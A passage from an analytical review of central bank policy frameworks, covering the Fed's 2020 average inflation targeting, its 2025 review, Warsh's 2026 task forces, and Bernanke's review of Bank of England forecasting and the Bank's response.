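Eggertsson and Kohn argue that the September 2020 guidance made the bias worse. Taken literally, it set no limit on inflation as long as employment was below its maximum, and after the pandemic nobody could say with confidence what the maximum was. The link to bond purchases delayed rate increases further for no good economic reason, since the Fed could have raised rates while still winding the purchases down. They accept that the guidance arguably went further than the framework required.

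Both pairs of economists therefore blame the guidance. Eggertsson and Kohn also partly blame the statement behind it, citing averaging and the "shortfalls" wording, but Romer and Romer largely do not. Rewriting the statement would remove any bias in its wording, but it would do less to prevent similar guidance, which the Committee could issue under almost any statement.

### Measuring how the Fed reacted

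Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025), in *Did the Fed Do What It Said?*, set the documents aside and estimated how the Fed's interest rate had responded to the economy. Their equation is

rate = constant + a × last month's rate + b × inflation + c × average inflation + d × unemployment

Average inflation here covers the previous 18 months. If the Fed responds to current inflation, b should be positive and c close to zero. If it responds to the average, the reverse should hold.

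| | 1984–2019 | August 2020 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Months of data | 431 | 57 |
| b, response to inflation | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| c, response to average inflation | −0.005 | 0.172 |
| d, response to unemployment | −0.027 | −0.012 |

Before 2020 the Fed responded to current inflation and showed no sign of responding to average inflation. Afterwards it was the other way round. Cardamone and colleagues conclude that the Fed did what it had said it would. They also calculate that under the old pattern the interest rate would have started to rise much sooner and peaked lower.

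These estimates are good evidence that the Fed was slow, but they only weakly support averaging as the reason. They can therefore be right even if averaging hardly mattered, as Romer and Romer found. An 18-month average rises later than inflation, so a central bank that reacts late for any reason will seem to be following the average. The Fed could have produced the same estimates by waiting for maximum employment or by trusting a poor forecast. The equation also describes a different policy from the one the Fed announced. In the equation, the Fed responds to the average for nearly five years, whether that average is high or low. Richard Clarida, who had led the 2019–2020 review, said that averaging would affect only the date of the first rate rise, after which the Fed would return to ordinary inflation targeting.

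Cardamone and colleagues are cautious about drawing stronger conclusions. Their alternative interest rate path uses actual inflation and unemployment, although earlier rate rises would have changed both. In a simple model of the economy, they found that responding to average inflation makes a surge in demand more inflationary but gives better results after a supply shock. Economists still dispute whether demand or supply mattered more after the pandemic.

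Estimates of the framework's effect on inflation vary widely. Cardamone and colleagues cite a study of bond markets that attributes about half of the post-pandemic rise in inflation to a weaker response by the Fed, and another study that finds average inflation targeting added about one percentage point to inflation. Employ America cites a 2024 study by David Reifschneider, who found that starting to tighten aggressively in mid-2021 would have lowered inflation only modestly and raised unemployment significantly.

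### Powell's defence and the forecasts

Powell maintained throughout 2021 that the framework left the Fed free to act. In November he told reporters that it contained an "off-ramp", a long-standing paragraph that would let the Committee respond to high inflation before reaching maximum employment. He had explained in August that he did not want to take it because, if inflation was temporary, a rate rise would take effect after the need for it had passed and people would lose jobs needlessly. In November 2022, when inflation had proved lasting, he gave up part of this position. He said of the promise to wait for both maximum employment and price stability, "I don't think I would do that again."

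Employ America also argues that the framework did not constrain the Fed, and blames the forecast. In September 2021 officials expected core inflation of only 2.3% in 2022, and private forecasters still expected the same in November. Nobody could have been expected to allow for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On this view, raising rates two or three meetings earlier would have made little difference, especially since the Fed then raised them faster to make up for the delay.

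If the forecast was the whole explanation, the Fed's decisions should look sensible when judged by that forecast. Romer and Romer (2026), in *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, apply a test of this kind to each stage of Powell's eight years as chair. They add up two gaps, using forecasts for about a year ahead:

outlook = (forecast inflation − 2) + (normal unemployment − forecast unemployment)

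The Fed would normally set its rate above neutral when the sum is positive and below neutral when it is negative. (Neutral here includes inflation, so it is about 2 points higher than the inflation-adjusted neutral rate.) In December 2021, the Committee forecast core inflation of 2.7% and unemployment of 3.5% at the end of 2022, and it put normal unemployment at 4.0%. Inflation would therefore be 0.7 points above the 2% target and unemployment 0.5 points below normal, for a sum of 1.2 points. Yet the Committee left its rate almost 2.4 points below neutral.

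The test relies on an estimate of normal unemployment, which the Fed had reason to distrust after the 2010s. But leaving unemployment out still gives an outlook of 0.7 points for December 2021. The mistaken forecast explains why the Fed saw no emergency, but not why its rate was near zero.

Romer and Romer conclude that leaving the rate unchanged for so long was not reasonable, though they call Powell a hero and praise his response to the pandemic and the rapid rate rises of 2022. They think the Committee stuck to its guidance because it still held the beliefs behind the framework, which were that low inflation would return and that a very strong labour market did great good and would add little to inflation.

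### What one episode can settle

If those beliefs caused the delay, the framework may have reflected them more than it contributed to the delay. In July 2019, a year before it adopted the framework, the Committee cut rates with unemployment at 3.7%. The same people working under the old statement might also have waited in 2021. Nobody can test this, because only one surge of inflation has occurred under the framework, and it coincided with a pandemic, unusually large government spending and forecasts that were wrong almost everywhere. The Committee also issued its guidance three weeks after the statement, so there was no long period when only one of them applied.

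Inflation rose in most advanced economies, including those whose central banks had different frameworks, and the Bank of England's forecasts failed in the same years. The Fed's framework was therefore unlikely to be the main cause of American inflation. But the comparison is weak evidence on whether the framework delayed the Fed's response. Other central banks may have been slow for reasons of their own, and even a harmful delay could have added only a percentage point or two to a worldwide surge in inflation.

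The guidance is easier to judge because its weakness was visible when the Committee issued it in September 2020. The Committee did not specify what the Fed would do if inflation rose well above 2% while employment was still recovering. Anyone could have raised that question at the time without making a forecast, and Kaplan came close to raising it in his dissent. The staff's simulations for the 2019–2020 review had not covered this case.

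### The 2025 review

The Fed, still under Powell, began its next scheduled review in January 2025. *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review* (Leduc, Paulson and colleagues, 2025) describes a process much like the first. The Fed held another round of public Fed Listens events and an academic conference in May. Staff wrote ten papers, which the Committee discussed over several meetings. The Committee again took the 2% inflation goal as given and did not look closely at its tools, such as forward guidance. On 22 August it published a new statement without the averaging strategy or the "shortfalls" wording.

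The analysis was broader than in 2019 and paid more attention to supply shocks. Average inflation targeting still did better than ordinary inflation targeting when interest rates were stuck at the lower bound. Most of that advantage disappeared if the Fed used well-designed forward guidance instead, and it shrank further when inflationary shocks were more likely or normal interest rates were higher. Another paper found that responding only to shortfalls of employment raises inflation modestly in ordinary conditions but can make it rise rapidly when supply is short.

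The Fed's own errors got less attention. One of the ten papers examined why the staff's inflation forecasts had been wrong since 2019. It recommended looking at vacancies as well as unemployment and using models in which inflation can speed up suddenly, though it warned that what worked in the pandemic might not work in normal times. None of the papers, as Leduc and colleagues describe them, dealt mainly with the Committee's decisions in 2021 or with how the September 2020 guidance had affected them.

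Leduc and colleagues, all Fed employees, write that "nothing in that framework" had stopped the Committee from responding forcefully, and they cite its eventual rate rises as proof. Those rises show that the framework allowed a strong response, but not that it allowed a prompt one, which was what the critics had questioned.

The critics got much of what they wanted from the new statement, and less on how the Committee works.

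| What outside critics asked for | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Respond to employment that is too high as well as too low (Romer and Romer) | The Committee dropped "shortfalls" |
| Keep averaging, but only for times when rates are at the lower bound (Romer and Romer) | The Committee dropped averaging altogether |
| Define maximum employment as the highest level consistent with stable prices (Eggertsson and Kohn) | Staff used this definition in their analysis |
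| Test the framework against more and different scenarios (Eggertsson and Kohn) | Staff paid more attention to supply shocks and looked for strategies that work in many conditions |
| Use forward guidance sparingly (Romer and Romer) or make it more flexible (Eggertsson and Kohn) | The review did not go deeply into the Fed's tools |
| Ask whether the Committee hears enough disagreement (Eggertsson and Kohn) | No staff paper on the subject |
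| Keep the "shortfalls" wording (Employ America) | The Committee dropped it |

The Committee went further than its critics by dropping inflation averaging. Romer and Romer, and Eggertsson and Kohn, had all seen value in it for times when rates are at zero and inflation is too low. That danger seemed pressing in 2020 but remote by 2025. If it returns, the Fed may have to invent something similar again.

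The request about disagreement deserved more attention than it got. After the two votes against the guidance in September 2020, no member dissented until March 2022, when James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed wanted a half-point rate rise. Yet this was one of the most uncertain periods the Fed has faced. Eggertsson and Kohn suspect that once the Committee had agreed on its guidance, members considered the matter closed until the conditions were met. The review could have asked members whether this was true.

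### Warsh's task forces

Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in 2026, announced five task forces on 17 June, after his first rate-setting meeting as chair, rather than wait for the next five-year review. Their subjects are communications, the Fed's balance sheet (the bonds and other assets it holds), economic data, the effect of AI and other new technologies on productivity and jobs, and how the Fed understands and responds to inflation (Federal Reserve, 2026). The inflation task force reopens questions that the Committee had supposedly settled ten months earlier.

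Each task force has three co-leaders from outside the Fed. The co-leaders include Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, and Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for his work with large datasets. Fed staff support the task forces, whose findings go to the FOMC. According to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026), Warsh expected to hear their first thoughts in the autumn and hoped most would finish by the end of the year.

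No findings were known to have been published by early December. OFCE's *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026), a 3 November commentary from a French economic research institute, described the conclusions as still to come. In *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*, Warsh (2026) welcomed participants to a conference of the productivity task force on 16 November.

Having outsiders lead the review is a real change. Fed employees wrote the analysis for the Committee in both earlier reviews, and they had little reason to dwell on their employer's mistakes. King and Chetty have their own reputations and do not depend on the Fed for their careers. Warsh was not chair in 2021, so he has less to lose than Powell had from a frank account of that year. The Fed also has much to explain, because inflation had been above its goal for almost six years, as Warsh (2026) acknowledged in October in *Transcript of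 Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*.

But the task forces are less protected from management's influence than the IMF's evaluation office, which is independent and chooses its own topics. Warsh chose the topics and the people, and his opinions on several of the topics are well known. He has long argued that the Fed owns too many bonds. Rugaber (2026), in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*, reports that Warsh also wants the Fed to say less about future interest rates and expects AI to transform the economy.

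The three leaders of the productivity panel know AI well, but all have ties to companies that gain from high expectations of it. Marc Andreessen is a major investor in AI companies, Asha Sharma is an executive at Microsoft, and Charles Jones is a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. Their conclusion matters for interest rates because faster productivity growth lets the economy expand more quickly without inflation. If the Fed overestimated that growth, it could keep rates too low, much as it did in 2021 when it overestimated how strong the labour market could become without pushing up prices.

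Some evidence suggests that Warsh wants more than approval. Rugaber notes that most of the task force leaders are prominent figures in economics and business rather than longstanding critics of the Fed. Close observers of the Fed took the use of task forces as a sign that Warsh means to persuade his colleagues. He will need to, because the findings go to a Committee on which he has one vote, and several members think the current system for controlling interest rates works well. He also has limited influence over how much they speak. Sahm (2026), in *Work to Do*, observes that Warsh speaks less than earlier chairs but that other officials are talking as much as ever.

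Warsh may be right, so a report that agrees with him would not by itself prove bias. The balance sheet panel offers the clearest test, because there is already strong evidence against his position. The Fed's holdings were equal to about 6% of GDP before the 2008 crisis and 18% in September 2019, after two years of reductions. Even so, banks ran short of reserves that month and the Fed briefly lost control of short-term interest rates. Romer and Romer conclude from this episode that there is no realistic way to shrink the balance sheet substantially with few drawbacks, because banks now need far more reserves than they did before the crisis, partly to meet newer rules. Other economists have proposed changes to those rules that would reduce the need. If the panel recommends large cuts, it should explain how the Fed would avoid another September 2019 and what the drawbacks of changing the rules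 would be. The panel has about six months, a third of the time the IMF's outside reviewers thought a full evaluation should take.

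## The Bernanke review of forecasting at the Bank of England

In 2014 Kevin Warsh, who would put outsiders in charge of the Fed's task forces in 2026, reviewed as an outsider how the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee explains its decisions. In 2024 the Bank published a broader review by Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Fed during the 2008 financial crisis. UK inflation had by then peaked at 11.1%, against a target of 2%, and the Bank had not predicted it. Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had been about as accurate as those of other forecasters, but that the software and models behind them were poorly maintained.

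### What the Bank asked for

The Court of Directors, the Bank's governing board, commissioned the review in May 2023 and announced it that July. The Court asked how the Bank should forecast "in times of high uncertainty from big shocks and structural change", including the work of the staff, the models and the assumptions fed into them, and how the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) used the forecast to make and explain decisions. It did not want an "ex-post review of policy decisions", so Bernanke was not asked to judge whether the MPC had raised interest rates too late.

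*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) draws on about 60 interviews with members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), staff, journalists, investors, academics and other forecasters. Bernanke spent three weeks at the Bank before its decision of 2 November 2023 and watched the staff and the MPC build the forecast. With special permission, he also sat in on the meetings where the MPC chose the interest rate.

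The Bank's own evaluation office did much of the work, including the case studies and the collection of data from other central banks. This gave Bernanke quick access to evidence, but it meant that Bank employees gathered much of the evidence about their employer. Bernanke had little to fear from the Bank, but he had spent years running another central bank, so he was more likely to spot bad practice at the Bank than a mistake common to all central banks.

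The Court had commissioned a similar review eleven years earlier from David Stockton, a former Fed economist. Stockton (2012), in *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability*, found no flaw that needed urgent action and thought the Bank's models compared well with those of other central banks. He also made several criticisms, most of which Bernanke had to repeat.

| Stockton's concern or suggestion in 2012 | What Bernanke found |
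|---|---|
| Forecasts change too slowly because each starts from the last | Still the practice |
| Publish alternative scenarios | Published twice in 2015, then only occasionally |
| Staff change jobs too often to build up experience | Average time in a job was about three years |
| Have MPC members vote on the forecast | Not adopted |

The Bank's evaluation office examined the forecasting record again in 2015. Internal staff reports from that year analysed forecast errors in more detail than the Bank's published accounts, and Bernanke suggested building on that internal work. A few interviewees also remembered "forecast challenge" meetings, at which staff had once aired alternative views. Part of Bernanke's advice was to revive such meetings, which the Bank had let lapse.

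### How the Bank made its forecast

The MPC's nine members are the governor, four other Bank officials and four outsiders appointed by the government. It sets Bank Rate, the Bank's interest rate, eight times a year and publishes a three-year forecast with every second decision. When Bernanke visited, each forecast took five to six weeks to produce.

Staff began with the previous forecast and adjusted it for new data. They estimated the current quarter and the next one from recent figures, then used those estimates as the starting point for the longer forecast. MPC members questioned the results in a series of meetings and made their own adjustments. They then approved the forecast as their "best collective judgement", a phrase the Bank has never defined. Members who disagree with a rate decision can vote against it publicly, but they had no formal way to dissent from the forecast.

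The Bank's main model, COMPASS, dates from 2011. It is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a set of equations describing how households and firms plan ahead and respond to one another and to chance events. These households and firms use all available information, and in the long run they always expect 2% inflation. Inflation in the model therefore eventually returns to 2% after any shock, and it tended to return too quickly. COMPASS also has no detailed energy or financial sector. These limitations made it badly suited to an energy shock whose effects might last.

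Staff knew about these faults and no longer used COMPASS to estimate the effect of changing interest rates. They used it mainly to combine the results of other models with human judgment and to keep the totals consistent. They had to transfer many results between models by hand, and their database software was so dated that finding a data series or drawing a chart could require extra programs. Producing the forecast with these tools was slow and took up most of the staff's time, which left little for repairing them.

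Judgment allowed the Bank to keep using faulty models. Suppose a model predicts 3% wage growth, but wages keep growing by 4%. Staff add a point to the forecast, which makes it accurate, and repairing the model no longer seems urgent. The Bank carried these adjustments from one forecast to the next, so the extra point could outlast the reason for adding it. The adjusted model would still be wrong about other things, such as how much wage growth would slow if Bank Rate rose.

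MPC members had made an adjustment of this kind because they thought the models understated how strongly and persistently inflation pushes up wages. They may well have been right. Bernanke accepted that forecasters will always need judgment, but he argued that if they keep having to make the same correction, the model or their view of the economy may be wrong. Staff recorded the adjustments, but their systems made it hard to work out afterwards which adjustments had helped.

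The Bank also gave its economists little reason to stay in the same job and fix the models. In Bernanke's staff survey, 45 people had been promoted only by applying for a vacancy, 18 only within their existing job, and 22 in both ways. Staff with doctorates were often the best qualified to build models, but only 45% of them spent a moderate or substantial amount of time on the forecast or related analysis, compared with 73% of staff without doctorates. Many of those with doctorates believed that publishing research would help their careers more than forecasting would, as did some IMF desk economists.

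### Forecasting with somebody else's interest rate

Because the Bank assumed that Bank Rate would follow the path expected in financial markets, it could publish a forecast that no member believed.

Suppose each extra percentage point on Bank Rate lowers inflation two years ahead by 0.5 points and growth by 0.6 points. Investors expect a rate of 6%, while the MPC thinks 4% will be enough.

| Assumed Bank Rate | Inflation in two years | Growth in two years |
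|---|---|---|
| 6% (market path) | 1.0% | −0.9% |
| 4% (MPC's expectation) | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The Bank publishes the first row, and newspapers report a recession. If the MPC then sets the rate at 4%, as it expected to, and nothing unforeseen happens, the forecast errors are +1.0 points for inflation and +1.2 points for growth, even though the Bank did not misjudge the economy.

Investors who understand the method can work out what the MPC thinks, though most of the public never learned how. An inflation forecast well below 2% means that the MPC considers the market path for interest rates too high. But once investors lower their rate expectations, the published forecast is out of date. The signal had also become harder to read, because after larger shocks the MPC often published forecasts in which inflation returned to target only slowly.

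Something like this happened in November 2022. Market interest rates had risen sharply during an episode of financial instability, and the Bank's central forecast, based on the market path for rates, showed a long recession that never came. The Bank also published a forecast that held Bank Rate constant, which showed a much shallower recession. At the press conference, the governor said the MPC's view of the right rate was closer to that constant rate than the market path was, but the central forecast got more attention.

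The Bank made a similar assumption about government policy. It counted only measures that ministers had announced, because it was reluctant to anticipate their decisions. In February 2021 it forecast high unemployment because it assumed that the government's scheme for paying furloughed workers would end, although almost everyone expected it to be extended. In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession on the assumption, which few people shared, that the government would do nothing about soaring energy bills.

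The market path has other defects. The Bank averaged market prices over about three weeks, ending a week before the decision, so they could be out of date by the time it published. Market rates also include a risk premium, the extra return investors demand for uncertainty, so they can be higher than the rate investors actually expect. In the speech *Central reservations*, MPC member Taylor (2026) argues that this had distorted recent forecasts. The market path implied such tight policy that inflation should have fallen below 2%. To explain a forecast of about 2%, staff had to assume that spending would pick up for other reasons, but it didn't. Taylor thinks this partly explains a run of one-sided forecast errors from February 2025. He also considered the implied policy too tight, so the argument fits his preference for lower rates, but Bernanke found the same problem.

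### Everyone missed together

To judge whether the Bank had forecast unusually badly, Bernanke compared its forecasts with those of the Fed, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, and with the private Consensus Forecasts. The table shows the RMSE of inflation forecasts made a year ahead, in percentage points. It leaves out the Fed, whose forecasts cover different periods.

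| Forecaster | 2015–19 | Start of 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| ECB | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Private forecasts for the UK | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

The Bank's typical forecast error was about seven times as large after spring 2021 as before the pandemic. The Bank ranked fourth of the six central banks, but the ranking is weak evidence of skill because the last column covers only ten quarters, whose annual inflation rates overlap, and the countries depended on imported gas to very different degrees.

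Private forecasters are a fairer comparison because they forecast the same economy. Their inflation errors were almost identical to the Bank's, with a correlation of 0.97. In a formal test, Coroneo (2026) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the large recent errors.

Forecasters can have similar RMSEs even when their errors are in opposite directions. Over the last period, the RMSE for growth was 3.75 points for the Bank and 3.90 for private forecasters. Yet at one point in 2021 the Bank had overestimated annual growth by about 10 points and private forecasters had underestimated it by about as much, because the two had taken opposite views of how the economy would emerge from the pandemic.

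Bernanke saw little reason to single out the Bank for criticism. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames inflation on uniquely incompetent forecasters at the Bank, but it does not show that the forecasts were as good as they could have been. Forecasters may all be wrong at the same time because nobody could have predicted a pandemic and a war, or because they share a mistaken belief. The same doubt applies to the IMF staff's defence that most experts had missed the 2008 crisis.

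Central banks use similar models, hire economists with similar training and read one another's work. Private forecasters also study the Bank's forecast. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and Bernanke acknowledged that any faults of method were common to central banks. To find such faults, a reviewer has to examine how the forecast was made. For example, when the Bank later reran its August 2021 forecast with the actual inputs, about 2.5 points of the peak error remained unexplained.

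Bernanke proposed using such reruns to test for groupthink. If most errors come from events such as a jump in gas prices, groupthink is probably not to blame. If they come from faults the Bank keeps failing to correct, it needs to listen more to people who disagree with it. This test is more practical than asking whether people at the Bank hold similar opinions, but it can lead reviewers to excuse too much. Even though forecasters could not have predicted the invasion of Ukraine, they could have asked what a large rise in energy prices would do to inflation.

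David Hendry and John Muellbauer of Oxford University write in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* that the Bank dismissed as irrelevant a suggestion to test its model on the 1970s. Like the period of the 2022 inflation surge, that decade had a war, an energy shock and a wage-price spiral, in which wages and prices push each other up. They report that a model of UK inflation based on more than a century of data captures the 2022 surge well, though it predicted too much inflation for 2023. This suggests that the older data contained useful information, but it does not prove that the Bank could have forecast the surge, because the researchers published the results in 2023 and knew what had happened.

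### The twelve recommendations

Bernanke made four recommendations about tools and models, three about helping the MPC decide, four about communication and one about the order of work.

| | Purpose | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools and models | Modernise the data software quickly |
| 2 | Tools and models | Give staff more time to maintain and test models |
| 3 | Tools and models | Replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it |
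| 4 | Tools and models | Model expectations, wages, supply, energy, housing and finance more realistically |
| 5 | Decisions | Examine large errors and question old judgments regularly |
| 6 | Decisions | Reward expertise and make better use of staff with doctorates |
| 7 | Decisions | Give the MPC alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast |
| 8 | Communication | Publish some of those scenarios |
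| 9 | Communication | Put less weight on the central forecast, and warn when the MPC doubts its assumptions |
| 10 | Communication | Shorten the policy statement and use fewer numbers |
| 11 | Communication | Abolish fan charts and explain uncertainty in other ways |
| 12 | Order of work | Repair the tools first, with extra resources, and change policymaking and communication cautiously |

Bernanke comes closest to diagnosing the problem with the inflation forecasts in his fourth recommendation. He wanted models in which people can lose confidence in the 2% target, and in which higher prices can push up wages as well as wages pushing up prices. COMPASS was built on the assumption that people do not lose confidence in the target.

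The MPC could use the scenarios in the seventh recommendation to compare interest-rate paths, see the damage an energy shock might do, or check how badly a policy would turn out if one of the committee's beliefs about the economy were wrong. A single forecast cannot do this. For example, a forecast that inflation will reach 2% with Bank Rate at 5% does not show whether a rate of 4.5% would give a better result. Bernanke took this argument from Lars Svensson, whose check on past rate decisions also compares the results of different rates.

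The order of work mattered because the Bank's tools could not yet produce many scenarios. Some staff told Bernanke that scenarios took time away from the central forecast. Hendry and Muellbauer added that a scenario from a bad model is "worse than useless", because the model's equations may describe how people behaved under one policy and fail when the policy changes. They wanted the Bank to check first whether its equations had stayed accurate through past policy changes.

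On the day Bernanke's review came out, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all twelve recommendations, but left the design of the changes until later.

### The argument over fan charts

A fan chart shows the central forecast as a line that widens into shaded bands, each with a stated probability. The Bank began publishing fan charts in the 1990s, and other central banks copied them. The full fan was supposed to contain the actual outcome 90% of the time.

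The Bank based the width of the fan on its forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. The MPC could widen or narrow the fan, but rarely did. More often, members skewed it to show, for instance, that inflation was more likely to be above the central forecast than below it. The skew also determined the mean forecast, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by probability.

Bernanke objected mainly to this use of judgment. From what he saw, members chose the skew with little or no data to support it, so the bands looked more precise than they were. The Bank also drew separate charts for inflation, growth and unemployment, although a greater risk of high inflation should change the risks to the other two. Making the charts consistent would take hundreds of simulations. Few people looked at the charts. Most of the journalists and investors he interviewed thought they did little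 to inform the public, and the media rarely showed them.

Bernanke wanted to drop the mean forecasts and replace the fan charts with a regular section on uncertainty. It would include the record of past errors, an analysis of recent ones and a discussion of the main risks, illustrated by scenarios where useful. The Bank of England agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way of telling the public about risks, but was less sure that scenarios could replace them.

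Many economists who follow the Bank shared this doubt. *The Bernanke Review*, a King's College London collection of 28 essays edited by Aikman and Barwell, includes several qualified defences of fan charts. Kate Barker thought the existing charts had probably outlived their usefulness, but that scenarios would be worse at showing uncertainty about how a known shock will spread through the economy. Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, argued that there are a huge number of possible scenarios and that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart.

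David Aikman, one of the editors, objected that if a bank replaces its fan charts with scenarios, it gives up one of the few ways others can score its view of risk. People can check a fan chart against events. If about 36 of 40 outcomes fall inside the 90% band, the band was about right, and if only 25 do, it was probably too narrow. A scenario usually comes without a probability, so no one can tell from events that it was badly chosen.

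Taylor defended the fan charts in June 2026, soon after the Bank had published a set of scenarios with no central forecast. "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", he said, meaning that the uncertainty remains. Leaving out the chart may make the forecast look more certain than it is, and the Bank will then lose credibility when the forecast is wrong. He blamed the charts' poor reputation on faulty central forecasts, badly chosen skews and the lack of another tool for discussing extreme events. The Bank could fix all of these without abolishing the charts.

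McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument with two experiments in *Anchors aweigh*. In the first, 300 members of the British public and 75 experts looked at invented inflation forecasts in several formats. Around 80% of the public could read off the most likely outcome in every format. Accuracy varied far more between formats when they were asked for the chance that inflation would be within a given range. About half of the public answered correctly with a fan chart. Almost none did with a single line, which gives no information about probability, and most people gave a number when the correct answer was that nobody could tell.

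In the second experiment, people forecast inflation in an invented economy, saw the central bank's forecast drawn as either a single line or a fan, and revised their own forecasts. They then learned that the bank had been wrong and revised again. The researchers measured how far people's forecasts for the final year were from the bank's.

At first, people who had seen a fan chart were about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those who had seen a line. After a large miss in which inflation rose away from where the bank expected it to end, they were about 0.25 points closer to the best available forecast. McMahon and colleagues describe this as insurance. On those two figures alone, the fan helps more than it hurts if such a miss follows more than about one forecast in eight. Averaged over all kinds of miss, however, the fan made no detectable difference, and its advantage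 after a bad miss faded once the bank issued a new forecast.

The fan charts also helped to reduce overconfidence. When asked for a range that would almost certainly contain the outcome, most people gave one narrower than the range that had covered the middle half of past outcomes. People who had seen a fan chart gave somewhat wider ranges, especially if the chart covered 90% of outcomes rather than just 70%.

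These results weaken Bernanke's case that the charts communicate little, but they do not address his other objections. Participants were shown a chart and paid for accurate answers, whereas most of the public never sees the Bank's charts. The fans in the experiment were generated by simulations and were correct by construction, while the Bank's depended on the skew its Monetary Policy Committee chose. The experiments also did not test whether scenarios would work better.

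The evidence supports simplifying the fan chart more than abolishing it. Bernanke himself called past forecast errors a defensible basis for showing uncertainty and wanted the Bank to keep publishing them. The ECB already draws symmetrical fans from its past errors. The Bank could do the same and explain any lopsided risk in words or with a scenario. Readers could still check the Bank's probabilities, and the chart would no longer include a skew that committee members could not justify.

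### What the critics thought was missing

Several contributors to the King's College collection asked how the Bank had let its tools get so bad. Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* blamed its management and governance, and Robert Wood, an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics, wanted closer scrutiny by Parliament. Bernanke attributed the neglect to the pressure of producing each forecast, which explains why staff did not fix the tools but not why their managers let the problem continue for years. An answer would also have had to cover the Court, which oversees the Bank's resources and had received Stockton's report in 2012, but the Court had commissioned Bernanke's review and set its terms.

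The most common regret was that Bernanke did not recommend publishing the MPC's own interest-rate path, which would have removed the problem he had described. The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand already published such paths, and their staff told him that investors treated them as forecasts, not promises. Jagjit Chadha, then head of a British economic research institute, found it odd that Bernanke had not recommended the same for the Bank. But Adrian Pagan warned that people in Australia had taken a suggested path as settled and acted on it. Bernanke thought the change too consequential to recommend without further discussion. More central banks have since begun publishing rate projections, according to *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a study by the BIS, which is owned by central banks.

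There was also broad support for letting staff produce their own forecast, as they do at the Fed and the ECB. Jack Meaning of Barclays thought the MPC's forecast did two jobs badly, because members used it both to reach decisions and to explain them. Bernanke was reluctant to break up a long-standing collaboration between staff and members. But a separate staff forecast would also help later reviewers, who could compare it with the version the MPC approved to see whether members' adjustments had improved the forecast.

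Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarise the responses in a journal article, *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*. They say the subjects Bernanke did not address include the rate path, the staff forecast and a version of the Fed's "dot plot", which shows each policymaker's view of the appropriate interest rate as an anonymous dot.

Other critics doubted that presentation had much to do with the inflation. The editors quote an unnamed economist who argued that the MPC had misjudged the state of the economy and the effect of its bond purchases, and would have made the same decisions with fan charts, scenarios or anything else. Hendry and Muellbauer blame too much faith that people would go on expecting low inflation. Bernanke's fourth recommendation is consistent with this view, but he did not estimate how much of the error came from that belief.

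Bernanke briefly compared the decisions of seven central banks. With hindsight, all seven were slow to raise rates, and the Bank of England started earlier than four of them. The terms of reference kept him from going much further, which also limited what he could learn about the forecast. Some people at the Bank wondered whether the MPC used the forecast to make its decisions or to justify them afterwards. To find out, a reviewer would have to compare what members believed before particular decisions, such as those of 2021, with the forecasts they then published.

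## How the Bank of England acted on the Bernanke review

In April 2024 the Bank of England promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. He had advised it to repair its tools first, but by late 2026 it had changed what it publishes more than the models behind its forecasts. It had also begun to publish evaluations of its forecasts, along with the data and code outsiders need to check them.

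### What changed quickly and what did not

The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Court of Directors* (2024) record its first deadline, which was to tell the public by the end of the year what it proposed to change. Clare Lombardelli, the deputy governor for monetary policy, did so on 25 November 2024. She announced a reform of the "whole nose to tail process" of making and explaining policy, according to Dojan in *Bank of England to embark on largest reform since gaining independence*. Two years later, the results of the reform were uneven.

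| Area | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Central forecast | Since November 2025, a baseline that a majority of the MPC finds reasonable |
| Publication | Scenarios | In every quarterly report since November 2025 |
| Publication | Members' own views | Each member now explains theirs in the minutes |
| Models and data | Energy prices | Better treatment in COMPASS, the Bank's main model, since February 2025 |
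| Models and data | Past errors | First evaluation report and code published in January 2026 |
| Models and data | Wages, prices and expectations | Better models still to come in mid-2026 |
| Models and data | Interest-rate assumption | Still the market path in July 2026 |

A committee can reword its statement between meetings, but rebuilding a model takes years, and the staff who do it also have to produce a forecast every quarter. Taylor, an MPC member, said in June 2026 that new charts, shorter statements and published scenarios were only a small part of what Bernanke had advised. He expected the largest gains to come from unfinished work on the models, and wanted a new version of COMPASS with a better account of the labour market.

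The new publications may be slowing that work. *Bernanke Report Added Burden On BOE* (Commons) reports that Andrew Sentance, a former MPC member, said in February 2026 that the Bank's response to the review had put extra pressure on its staff and resources. Bernanke had found that producing each forecast already left staff little time to repair their tools.

The Bank deliberately kept some of its practices. Its forecasts still include only the tax and spending plans that ministers have announced. When the Court discussed Bernanke's review, directors heard that it would be unwise for the Bank to appear to make fiscal forecasts.

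### A forecast that a majority finds reasonable

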